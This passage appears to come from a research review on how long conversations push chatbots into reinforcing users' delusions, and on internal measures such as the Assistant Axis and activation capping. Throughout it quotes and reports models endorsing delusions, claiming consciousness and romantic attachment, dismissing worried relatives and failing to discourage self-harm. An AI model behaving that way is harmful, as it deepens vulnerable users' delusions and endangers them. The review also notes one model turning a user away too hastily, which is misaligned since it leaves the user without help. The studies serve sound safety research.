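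In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) replayed one long conversation to five models. One of the researchers had created it with GPT-5 Instant on ChatGPT in September 2025 by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were interpreting his odd perceptions in terms of the simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. It was helping Lee keep a log of evidence, and he thought he could edit reality.

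The researchers then wrote new messages from Lee, including one about stopping his psychiatric medication and one about hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model answered twelve of these with no history, after 50 turns of the conversation and after all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and four protective ones, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help. The averages give each reply a risk score and a safety score.

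GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. It told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when given no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk score overall, but it already scored 1.65 with no history, and its rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

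The same history had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2's safety score had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79. The longer history gave the models more evidence about Lee's state of mind, as it would a clinician. Given only one message, GPT-5.2 rejected the simulation idea but still suggested perceptual tests that Lee could try. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design any. In another response, it quoted his earlier remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was certain of and called that a red flag.

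GPT-5.2 and Claude had dozens of delusional replies in their context, labelled as their own, and contradicted them anyway, so a history of such replies evidently doesn't force a model to write another. GPT-5.2 even apologised for "its" earlier replies, which GPT-5 Instant had written. In the donated logs, however, a chatbot's delusional replies predicted more of them, which Mehta and colleagues attributed largely to the chatbot staying consistent with itself.

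The comparison is based on twelve messages and, in nearly every case, a single reply to each. In two cases Nicholls and colleagues generated five more replies, which mostly took the same position as the first. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had been given. This may have influenced their ratings, but it is unlikely to explain a change as large as GPT-4o's.

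Real spirals can run to thousands of messages, far beyond 116 turns. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues therefore took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real chat histories of 18 of the people who had donated their logs. A model answered each user message in an excerpt, always with the original chatbot's earlier replies in its context, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers for 16 behaviours. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 of the messages that preceded each excerpt.

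In excerpts where users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies when it was given no extra messages, and in 41.1 per cent when it was given 350. The score covers every reply in an excerpt, so some of these failures may be replies to messages that weren't about suicide.

Part of the increase may also come from a change in the sample. The researchers included excerpts with fewer than 350 earlier messages at a depth of zero but not at 350. The higher figure therefore comes only from long conversations, whose users may have been harder to answer well. The researchers checked delusional behaviour and violence using the same excerpts at every depth, but they didn't do this for self-harm, for which they had only 40 excerpts from six people.

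GPT-5.2 became safer with more history, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less safe. The two studies start from different points, which may explain the difference. For GPT-5.2, the first 50 turns included the first clear signs that Lee was unwell. GPT-5.4 had up to 20 messages from the start, which were often enough to reveal a problem, so hundreds more probably added more of the shared story than new warning signs.

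A model could show both effects, recognizing the problem over the first few dozen messages and then responding to it less strongly over the next few hundred. Claude's safety score fell from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116, but that drop is small enough to be chance. Neither study tested one model across the whole range of conversation lengths.

### Separating length from content

Lee's conversation is longer and much stranger at turn 116 than at turn 50, so Nicholls and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the changes to length alone. They expect that an equally long but ordinary conversation would do much less harm. They think that to cause the changes, the story had to be both delusional and long enough, since most of the models avoided catastrophic failures when they answered the same messages without any history.

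Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically. For each group of behaviours, they fitted this equation to GPT-5.4's replies:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour ÷ 0.1)

Here β₁ estimates how much 100 extra messages change the rate of a behaviour when the share of the chatbot's earlier replies showing that behaviour stays the same. The estimated increase was about 6 percentage points for relationship behaviours, such as expressing love or claiming a unique bond, and about 4 points for delusional ones. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or encouragement of harm. If the effect on delusional behaviours stayed constant, 300 extra messages would add about 12 points to a starting rate of 15.6 per cent.

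The researchers conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated content. The equation supports this only in part, because it accounts for how many earlier replies showed the behaviour but not for how extreme they were, or for anything the user wrote. A user who spends 300 messages describing a shared past life changes the content of the conversation as well as its length. A cleaner test would lengthen the history with unrelated material, such as recipes and tax questions, and leave the delusional part unchanged.

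The "delusional" category is also broad. It includes mystical themes, which appeared in 41.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies to excerpts chosen for those themes. The model endorsed a delusion in only 1.2 per cent of its replies to excerpts chosen for endorsement of delusions. An increase in the whole category could therefore come mostly from mystical language.

Content can also have a large effect without a long conversation. When Lee declared his love with no earlier conversation, Grok answered that it had no emotions or consciousness. Nicholls and colleagues then added a few details to his message, so that it called the model Anima and mentioned discoveries Lee and the model had shared. Grok replied, "I choose you back," so the added details had much the same effect on it as 116 turns had on GPT-4o.

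Grok's written reasoning suggests why. Grok sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but never asked whether this was so. Moore and colleagues found similar reasoning in Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba. When a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", Qwen reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be scientifically sentient but was "alive" within the narrative. It then told the user that this was the mission it had been born for. Qwen had mistaken a sincere plan for agreed fiction. A long history contains more names, rituals and shared memories that look like parts of a story, which gives a model more chances to make this mistake.

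### Noticing the problem and acting on it

With no conversation history, Gemini 3 Pro warned Lee that seeing patterns others miss can be a sign of an approaching crisis and advised him to involve his prescriber before changing his medication. After 50 turns, it still told him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but the reason it gave was that they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches.

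Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame". The advice is sound, but the reason for it depends on the delusion. If Lee later decides that the drugs hide the glitches, the same reasoning will give him grounds to stop taking them. Claude occasionally did this too, as when it urged Lee not to recruit followers but assured him that "The ledger is real. Our resonance is real."

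In a final message, the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked each model to assess its own part. Gemini said that it had reinforced and systematised the delusions, while GPT-4o defended its replies. Gemini evidently had the relevant knowledge throughout, but used it properly only after the researchers revealed the test.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, measured the gap between noticing and acting. They based 30 fictional users on published cases and had a language model play each one in two versions, one distressed and the other equally distressed but also delusional. Both versions began with the same casual messages and talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else in the last four of 16 turns.

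In those last turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users who were distressed but not delusional to help in 37.2 per cent of its replies, but delusional users in only 8.3 per cent. Yet when the researchers had the models rate users' distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 94 to 100 per cent of turns with distressed users and in 88 to 99 per cent with delusional ones.

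GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies to delusional users, and they suggested help more often to these users than to the others. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also suggested help more often to delusional users, but it confirmed their beliefs in 41 per cent of its replies, so a reply that suggests help isn't necessarily safe.

Aquilina and colleagues also found that the longer a model had accepted a delusional user's premises, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). Among users who were distressed but not delusional, the correlation was weakly positive (0.26). A model can validate a user's emotions without accepting their premises, such as by saying that being watched sounds terrifying without agreeing that anyone is watching. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer suggestions of help, equally in both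 groups.

The researchers call the build-up of accepted premises "narrative debt" and hypothesize that it prevents a model from stepping in later. A correlation like this could also arise if some models readily accept premises and rarely suggest help for unrelated reasons. The simulated users also responded to what the models wrote, so each conversation developed differently. A replay test could check the hypothesis by replacing a few accepting replies with neutral ones and keeping everything else the same. How quickly the user's distress increased made no detectable difference.

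Nicholls and colleagues reached a similar view of flattery. They scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion and found that the two didn't reliably go together. Several of the most damaging replies took the simulation for granted and continued from there without any praise.

Aquilina and colleagues also tested remedies on the four open models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made its answers less harmful to users who were only distressed, but not to delusional ones. Models confirmed delusions less when they first checked for delusional beliefs and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. This remedy relies on the check, which was often wrong. OLMo missed 80 per cent of delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of turns in which the user was only distressed.

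Having the model summarise the conversation first made it less likely to suggest help. This is a concern for chats long enough that the software summarises them.

### When each model changed course

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day. Only the user's side is fixed and each model builds on its own replies, so this is not a replay test. The user starts with work stress and a question about online privacy. By day 10 he asks whether people like him are targets of a coordinated effort to alter their thoughts, and by day 13 he suspects that the same influence has reached his friends, co-workers and family.

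Four psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale, from naive engagement to a stable view of the messages as signs of a mental health problem. The table gives the days on which some of the models reached three milestones.

| Model | First treats it as a possible mental health problem | Settles on that view | First advises a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
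| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | Day 21 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never | Never |

Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories, each with a different failure. They consider Claude Haiku 4.5 too hasty. It told the user to stop talking to it on day 3, after he had reported a bad night spent worrying about being watched and asked what tracking technology could do. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but took on the role of his helper and never suggested a break. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older Claude models identified it late, and most did so inconsistently. The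 four models in the last row never identified it. As the user got worse, they gave him more emotional support and more psychological interpretation while still engaging with his suspicions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 don't fit any of these trajectories. Both changed course within a week, and Opus 4.5 was the only model to combine a lot of emotional support with regular advice to take a break. How quickly a model reacts isn't enough to judge it by, because an isolated man whom a chatbot turns away on day 3 may find a more agreeable one. In *Lost in Delusion*, Haiku 4.5 was also more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, although human annotators agreed poorly on that measure.

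A late change in a model's responses doesn't show that the earlier conversation had been preventing it. The messages became more alarming, so GPT-4o may have changed only because it had stronger evidence by day 22. Sending it that day's message in a new chat would help distinguish these explanations. The user also gets worse no matter what the model writes, so the experiment can't show whether a good answer on day 5 would have helped him.

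### Why a test can differ from the chatbot people use

When Moore and colleagues gave the donated histories to newer models, the replies were much better than the ones the users had received. GPT-4o's new replies were also much better, although it had written most of the original ones. For each column in this table, the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown that column's behaviour.

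| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
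| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a model can score low on bad behaviour and still fail to help. Larger models weren't always better. When one user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things", GPT-5.4 agreed that it had happened, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense. More reasoning before the reply made no clear difference to how GPT-5.4 responded.

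GPT-4o's rate fell from 85.4 to 36.7 per cent, but that doesn't mean the model had become safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a chatbot's replies has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion. About one in 18 ten-reply excerpts will then contain eight or more such replies. If researchers collect only those excerpts and run the same chatbot on them again, its rate will drop from at least 80 per cent to about 50, though the chatbot hasn't changed. Moore and colleagues looked for excerpts with high rates, so they expected a drop of this kind.

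The rerun included at most 20 messages, while the users' chatbots could also draw on the earlier conversation, a system prompt and perhaps memories from other chats, all of which may have contributed to the original replies. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Nicholls and colleagues used one from May 2024. Both versions predate the updates of spring 2025, when Brooks was using ChatGPT and reports of spirals multiplied. These tests may therefore make GPT-4o look safer than it was for many of the people it harmed.

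Moore and colleagues offer the anonymised excerpts to other researchers under a licence. They haven't released the longer histories, which would be too hard to anonymise, so outsiders can repeat the comparison of models but not the test of depth.

A test through the programming interface can also make a chatbot look worse than it does in the product. Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech created in 2025, runs entirely through that interface. The model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user in 20-turn conversations with 30 openings. It is told to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking but not to start such thinking itself. GPT-5 grades the replies. In early results The Decoder reported, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored more than 86 points, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 22.4. GPT-5 graded its own replies too, which is a reason to check the scores against human ones.

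*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit based at Princeton University, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 14 openings by Paech, a co-author. It tested both models through the API and in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. According to OpenAI, the API versions correspond to the models in ChatGPT. For every reply, two assistants rated the strength of each behaviour they saw and added up the ratings.

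GPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behaviour per reply through the interface and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where it also scored about 40 times as high for suggesting outside help. GPT-5 averaged 1.95 points through the interface and 2.26 in ChatGPT, a difference well within the margin of error. No simple correction would therefore convert an interface score into a ChatGPT score.

Kirgis and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but they mention that some of the "GPT-4o" replies in ChatGPT may have come from another model. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there was no sign that the interface did the same. Their audit didn't test memory, because they used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

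In ChatGPT itself, the two models suggested outside help about equally often on average, but that average hides how each changed over the conversation. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. One assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early in a conversation and then, after about turn 7, "started to escalate rapidly".

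Even the same interface can give different results within weeks. In August 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour on these openings. In October, under the same model name, the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar factor. Nicholls and colleagues had created Lee's conversation with GPT-5 Instant in September, between the two tests. Scores for models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also reflect the models as they were when tested, and their makers have since released newer ones.

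Scoring adds further uncertainty. The two Princeton assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. The automated judge used in *DelusionEval* had matched the human majority on about 80 per cent of messages in an earlier check. Errors on that scale hardly affect the contrast between Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, since the same judge scored both. They matter much more for a figure as low as GPT-5.4's 1.2 per cent, most of which could come from a few wrong labels.

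The logs may also have contained clues that the models were being tested. To anonymise the logs, Moore and colleagues replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles. These names look odd in a romantic late-night chat. A model that recognised the test might have answered more carefully than it would have with the original user.

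## What changes inside the model as a conversation grows

With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record and alter the numbers a model computes while it reads a conversation. This lets them study how the conversation's history changes the computation behind a reply, which replay tests don't reveal. Some of this work concerns delusional conversations, but models' opinions and manner also drift in ordinary ones.

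### Drift without a delusion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to their context, and then repeated the question. In one task, two models from different companies debated a moral dilemma or whether to comply with a risky request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions.

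That figure counts answers that switched from one of two options to the other. It doesn't measure how far each answer moved, and a nearly undecided model could switch under slight pressure. But when the researchers asked for ratings from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. One model had accepted each safety request and another had refused it, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusals apparently helped persuade its opponents that a request could be harmful. GPT-5 changed its positions easily, but its later answers weren't necessarily worse than its earlier ones.

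The researchers also gave the models tools and looked at what their tool choices implied about their beliefs, just as booking a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy for veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's tool choices had changed in 40.6 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 changed only 24.9 per cent of its stated positions but 40.0 per cent of its tool choices, so asking a model for its opinion can make its views seem more stable than they are. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated positions changed early, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew.

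Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated political positions after reading up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, and the changes tended to follow the politics of the text. Grok 4 only read the text and was not trained on it, so a new conversation would start from the old positions. *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary for AIhub, opens by incorrectly describing the reading as training.

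It's unclear which parts of the text changed Grok 4's positions. On ten questions selected for a follow-up test, the model still changed 83 to 90 per cent of its positions after reading conservative works with the most relevant sentences blacked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing matters more than particular information. But the model also changed 90 per cent of its positions after reading only fifty of the most relevant sentences, so those sentences and the rest of the text each seem to have been enough.

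None of these tasks separates the length of the context from its content. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly to write software. They cut each session at several points and asked the model something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language. A model that might say it has no preferences in a new chat may answer "Python" after hours of debugging. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same turns.

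In a test of one session on 23 models, 17 sounded less like their usual selves after the real session than after the filler, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the difference appeared within the first tenth of the session and then shrank slightly. The software had summarised the history 169 times to save space, which on average had almost no effect. In this setting, the content changed the model's manner early on, and further length did not increase the change.

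The measured size of the effect depends on which model does the grading. Five grading models gave conflicting results on whether the average drift was positive, but consistent results on which models drifted more. Naming a favourite language is also very different from endorsing a delusion. Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026 and found strong drift in Claude Opus 5, almost none in GPT-6, and an intermediate amount in Claude Fable 5.1.

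### How far one reply carries over into the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how often models repeat a behaviour from one reply to the next. They built conversations of 20 alternating messages from existing question sets, choosing each question to resemble the one before. They labelled whether each answer contained a false statement, a refusal or sycophancy, depending on the question set.

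They treated the labels as a Markov chain, a sequence where the chance of each state depends only on the one before it. The chance that a behaviour appears again after a reply that contains it, and the chance that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't, together describe how persistent it is. If the previous reply makes no difference, the behaviour has a fixed chance p of appearing and 1 − p of being absent, so the two chances add up to 1. A sum above 1 indicates persistence.

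When the user suggested a wrong answer, three open models agreed an average of 25 per cent of the time if they had just agreed with another wrong answer, and 11 per cent of the time if they had not. The probabilities of sycophancy following sycophancy (0.25) and of its absence following its absence (0.89) add up to 1.14. This sum averaged 1.31 across all the question sets. Refusals persisted most, at nearly 1.6, and false statements least, at about 1.1.

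The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 also determines how fast the effect fades. In a simple Markov chain with a sum of 1.14, one reply makes a difference of 14 percentage points to the next reply and 2 points (0.14 × 0.14) to the one after. With a sum of 1.31, the differences over the next three replies are 31, 10 and 3 points. The real effect lasted somewhat longer, because the models' behaviour two and three replies earlier still had a small direct influence.

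The researchers then looked for the same persistence inside the models. For every token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Simhi and colleagues averaged the arrows at the start of answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false statements.

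Behaviours with wider angles were also more persistent (correlation 0.78). When a model changed from one behaviour to its opposite, its activations turned through only about three-quarters of the full angle on average, as if part of the earlier state remained. The researchers call this combination of a wide angle and an incomplete turn a "geometric trap".

The models often left their previous state, and most of the persistence disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. "Trap" is therefore too strong a word for what they found. The angles stayed much the same after the shuffling, so a wide angle can't keep a model in the same state by itself.

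The shuffled conversations also suggest that part of the result arises simply because consecutive questions are similar. A model that knows little about opera will get two opera questions in a row wrong, even if the first answer has no influence on the second. To check this, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions after different kinds of previous reply. The sums for refusals were only 1.05 and 1.17, while those for sycophancy were 1.13 when the user suggested a wrong answer and 1.20 when the suggestion was right. Similar questions probably explain much of why refusals persist, but sycophancy seems to carry over by itself.

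Among the leading models of late 2025, GPT-5 scored 1.05 for sycophancy about wrong answers and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99, which is practically no persistence. These scores are only partly reassuring because each question in the test stands alone, while in a delusional spiral each question builds on claims the model has already accepted.

### The Assistant Axis

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how earlier text influences the current reply through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model stores "keys", which indicate what kind of information is there, and "values", which contain the information. When the model processes a later token, it finds the relevant keys and uses the matching values. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens.

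The stored information is much richer than the words, but the model can reconstruct all of it from them. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually recomputes everything from the transcript, and the same model arrives at nearly the same activations. Drift therefore comes from how the model processes the text, not from a hidden state that builds up separately.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of this internal state that represents which character the model is playing. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions per character. Another model removed the answers that weren't in character. The researchers averaged the activations from the remaining answers to get one vector for each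 character, or two if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes only in part.

They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. The direction with the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' normal assistant character was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other main directions.

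The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the normal assistant − average activations over all fully played characters

A reply's position on the axis indicates how close the model is to its assistant character. The assistant end is associated with being transparent and grounded, and the other end with being enigmatic and dramatic.

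To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added to the models' activations along it, a technique called steering. Without steering, Qwen said it was Qwen, a language model, when told to act as a debugger and asked its name. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose when they were steered further.

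This may help explain why "awakened" chatbots from different companies sound alike. If several models have a mystical style at the far end of the same axis, anything that moves them away from the assistant end could produce it, even if users don't ask for it and the personas don't copy one another. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o produced most of the known cases, and nobody outside OpenAI can look for the axis in that model.

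Part of the axis exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. The researchers steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had been trained only to predict text. When they steered these models towards the assistant end of the axis, the self-descriptions the models generated were more often of therapists or consultants and less often of someone with a religious purpose. Later training seems to build the assistant from human characters the model had already learned.

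### Which conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations for each topic and pair of models. Replies stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it when users talked about emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

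The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning, to see which kinds came before replies at either end of the axis.

| Before replies far from the assistant end | Before replies close to the assistant end |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to drop its "routine" about being constrained by training | Asking for a checklist or another limited task |
| Demanding to know what something feels like to the model | Asking a technical question |
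| Asking for text in a particular, more personal voice | Asking for edits to a draft |
| Confiding something painful, such as hands that shook throughout a pottery class | Asking how to do something practical |

Confiding in a chatbot is normal, and a message about shaking hands is not delusional. It's worrying that such messages weaken the assistant character, because distressed users need the model's usual caution most.

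The models in Lu and colleagues' conversations had no system prompt, so attending less and less to one can't explain why they drifted from the character they had learned in training. Li and colleagues gave that explanation in 2024 for copies of Llama 2 70B, which drifted from the character defined in their prompt within eight rounds of talking to each other, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

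In a separate case study, a simulated user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness. Qwen was careful at first and said it wasn't aware in the way the user was, but added that it was "not just pattern matching". The user responded to this by saying they could feel something else happening. As the user kept pushing, Qwen's replies moved down the axis. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered, "You're touching the edges of something real." It later dismissed a worried relative because "she can't see what you see" and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. ChatGPT had dismissed Allan Brooks's brother in much the same way.

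Position on the axis is a rough warning sign at best. In another test, the researchers had Qwen play a character, then asked it for something harmful. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to comply, though the correlation was moderate. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was much worse. A model can also do harm while staying at the assistant end. GPT-4o flattered Brooks almost from the start, and if flattery is part of a model's normal character, it won't show up as drift on the axis.

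### Activation capping

If drifting along the axis causes the bad replies, preventing the drift should improve them. Lu and colleagues did this with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position on the axis, and τ (tau) is the minimum position. If the position is above τ, the term min(h·v − τ, 0) is zero and nothing changes. If it's below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the position up to τ.

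Suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, the minimum was 5, and the axis pointed along the first number, so that v = (1, 0). Activations of (2, 7) have a position of 2, which is 3 below the minimum, so the formula changes them to (5, 7). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, stays the same. Activations of (6, 7) are already above the minimum, so the formula doesn't change them.

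In practice, the method has a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once. The researchers used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the minimum at about the position of the average assistant reply. This limit is tight enough that it must alter many ordinary replies as well as the unusual ones.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The prompts told the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request, so the figure is weak evidence of how capping affects delusions. A cut of that size would also leave many harmful replies, about 32 if 80 out of 100 such prompts had worked before.

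The evidence on delusions comes from the conversation about AI consciousness. When the researchers sent Qwen the same user messages with capping switched on, it discussed its possible consciousness more cautiously, did not encourage the user's theory, and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. This is better evidence than the original drift, because it shows that changing the model's position changes what it writes. But it's one conversation with a fixed script, and a real user who received the cautious replies might have argued, lost interest or gone to another chatbot. The researchers had also checked their final settings against their case studies.

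Only someone who runs the model can use capping, since it changes the model's computation. The three models tested were well behind the best of their time and didn't reason before answering. Lu and colleagues caution that a single straight line probably can't capture everything about the assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis in later experiments, but only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction.

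### What the model treats as true

Capping relies on a direction keeping its meaning throughout a conversation, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this meaning can change. They identified a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones, and made sure that it still worked when Gemma was playing a game of giving wrong answers. Then they had Gemma read conversations in which the assistant claimed to be conscious or praised the power of chakras (centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions).

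After these conversations, false answers about chakras or the model's consciousness looked true along this direction, and true ones looked false. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers also fell, from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. On general science, it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

In the role-plays by Sturgeon and colleagues, similar internal measures changed little when Llama spoke as someone from the past. The results may differ because Llama was playing somebody else, while Gemma was reading claims made in its own name.

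When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the internal measure flipped with each change of speaker. A shift in the measure therefore doesn't show that Gemma's beliefs have changed. The researchers interpret it as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. A story clearly labelled as fiction also had much less effect than a conversation with similar content, so the model evidently distinguishes between the two to some degree.

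A model deep in a delusional conversation may therefore still answer a question about chemistry or tax well, and the user may take this as proof that it is working normally. The researchers also found that steering in the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, so anyone using capping in conversations of several hundred messages would need to check that the axis still represents the same thing at the end.

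### The latest message or the accumulated past?

Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicted the model's next position on the axis well. They converted the meaning of each of 15,000 messages into a list of numbers and used it to predict the position of the reply. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, one practical question might be enough to return the model to its assistant persona. Simhi and colleagues, by contrast, describe a model that remains constrained by what came earlier in the conversation.

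The statistics don't fully support the conclusion. A reader can guess from the twelfth message of a conversation about machine consciousness what the earlier eleven were about, so that message would predict the model's position well even if the model were responding to all twelve.

The low figure of 10 per cent doesn't help to decide the matter either. Even if the latest message alone determined the position, and the past had no influence, that message would explain only (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation in the change, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the positions that two consecutive messages produce. If ρ is 0.8, this is exactly 10 per cent. A direct test would keep the last message the same and vary the history, or vary the last message and keep the history the same.

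The two studies also measure different things. The axis measures the general character of a reply, such as whether it sounds like a consultant or a prophet, while the Markov chain tracks whether a particular behaviour recurs when the next question is similar. A model could therefore return to a sober, professional tone and still agree with the same false claim.

The results are fairly consistent where they overlap. Most of the persistence disappeared when consecutive questions were unrelated, as one would expect if the latest message matters a great deal. People in a delusional spiral usually stay on one subject, so their latest message and the history push the model in the same direction. In the donated logs, a chatbot's delusional replies likewise made further ones more likely for several turns.

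A change of subject is therefore likely to restore a model's usual manner quickly. Ding and colleagues found that even a short reminder largely restored it after a coding session. Changing the subject may do much less to correct the delusion, because the old conversation is still in the context. Gemma's answers about chakras were wrong even though its accuracy on science questions was nearly unchanged. Checking whether a model has recovered therefore requires asking it about the disputed claim again.

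The model's own repeated behavior also matters, and a cautious habit can carry over as well as a harmful one. In the conversations with delusional users that Aquilina and colleagues simulated, long runs of hedging went with more suggestions of help (a correlation of 0.42), while runs of accepting the user's premises went with fewer.

### Context as evidence about who is speaking

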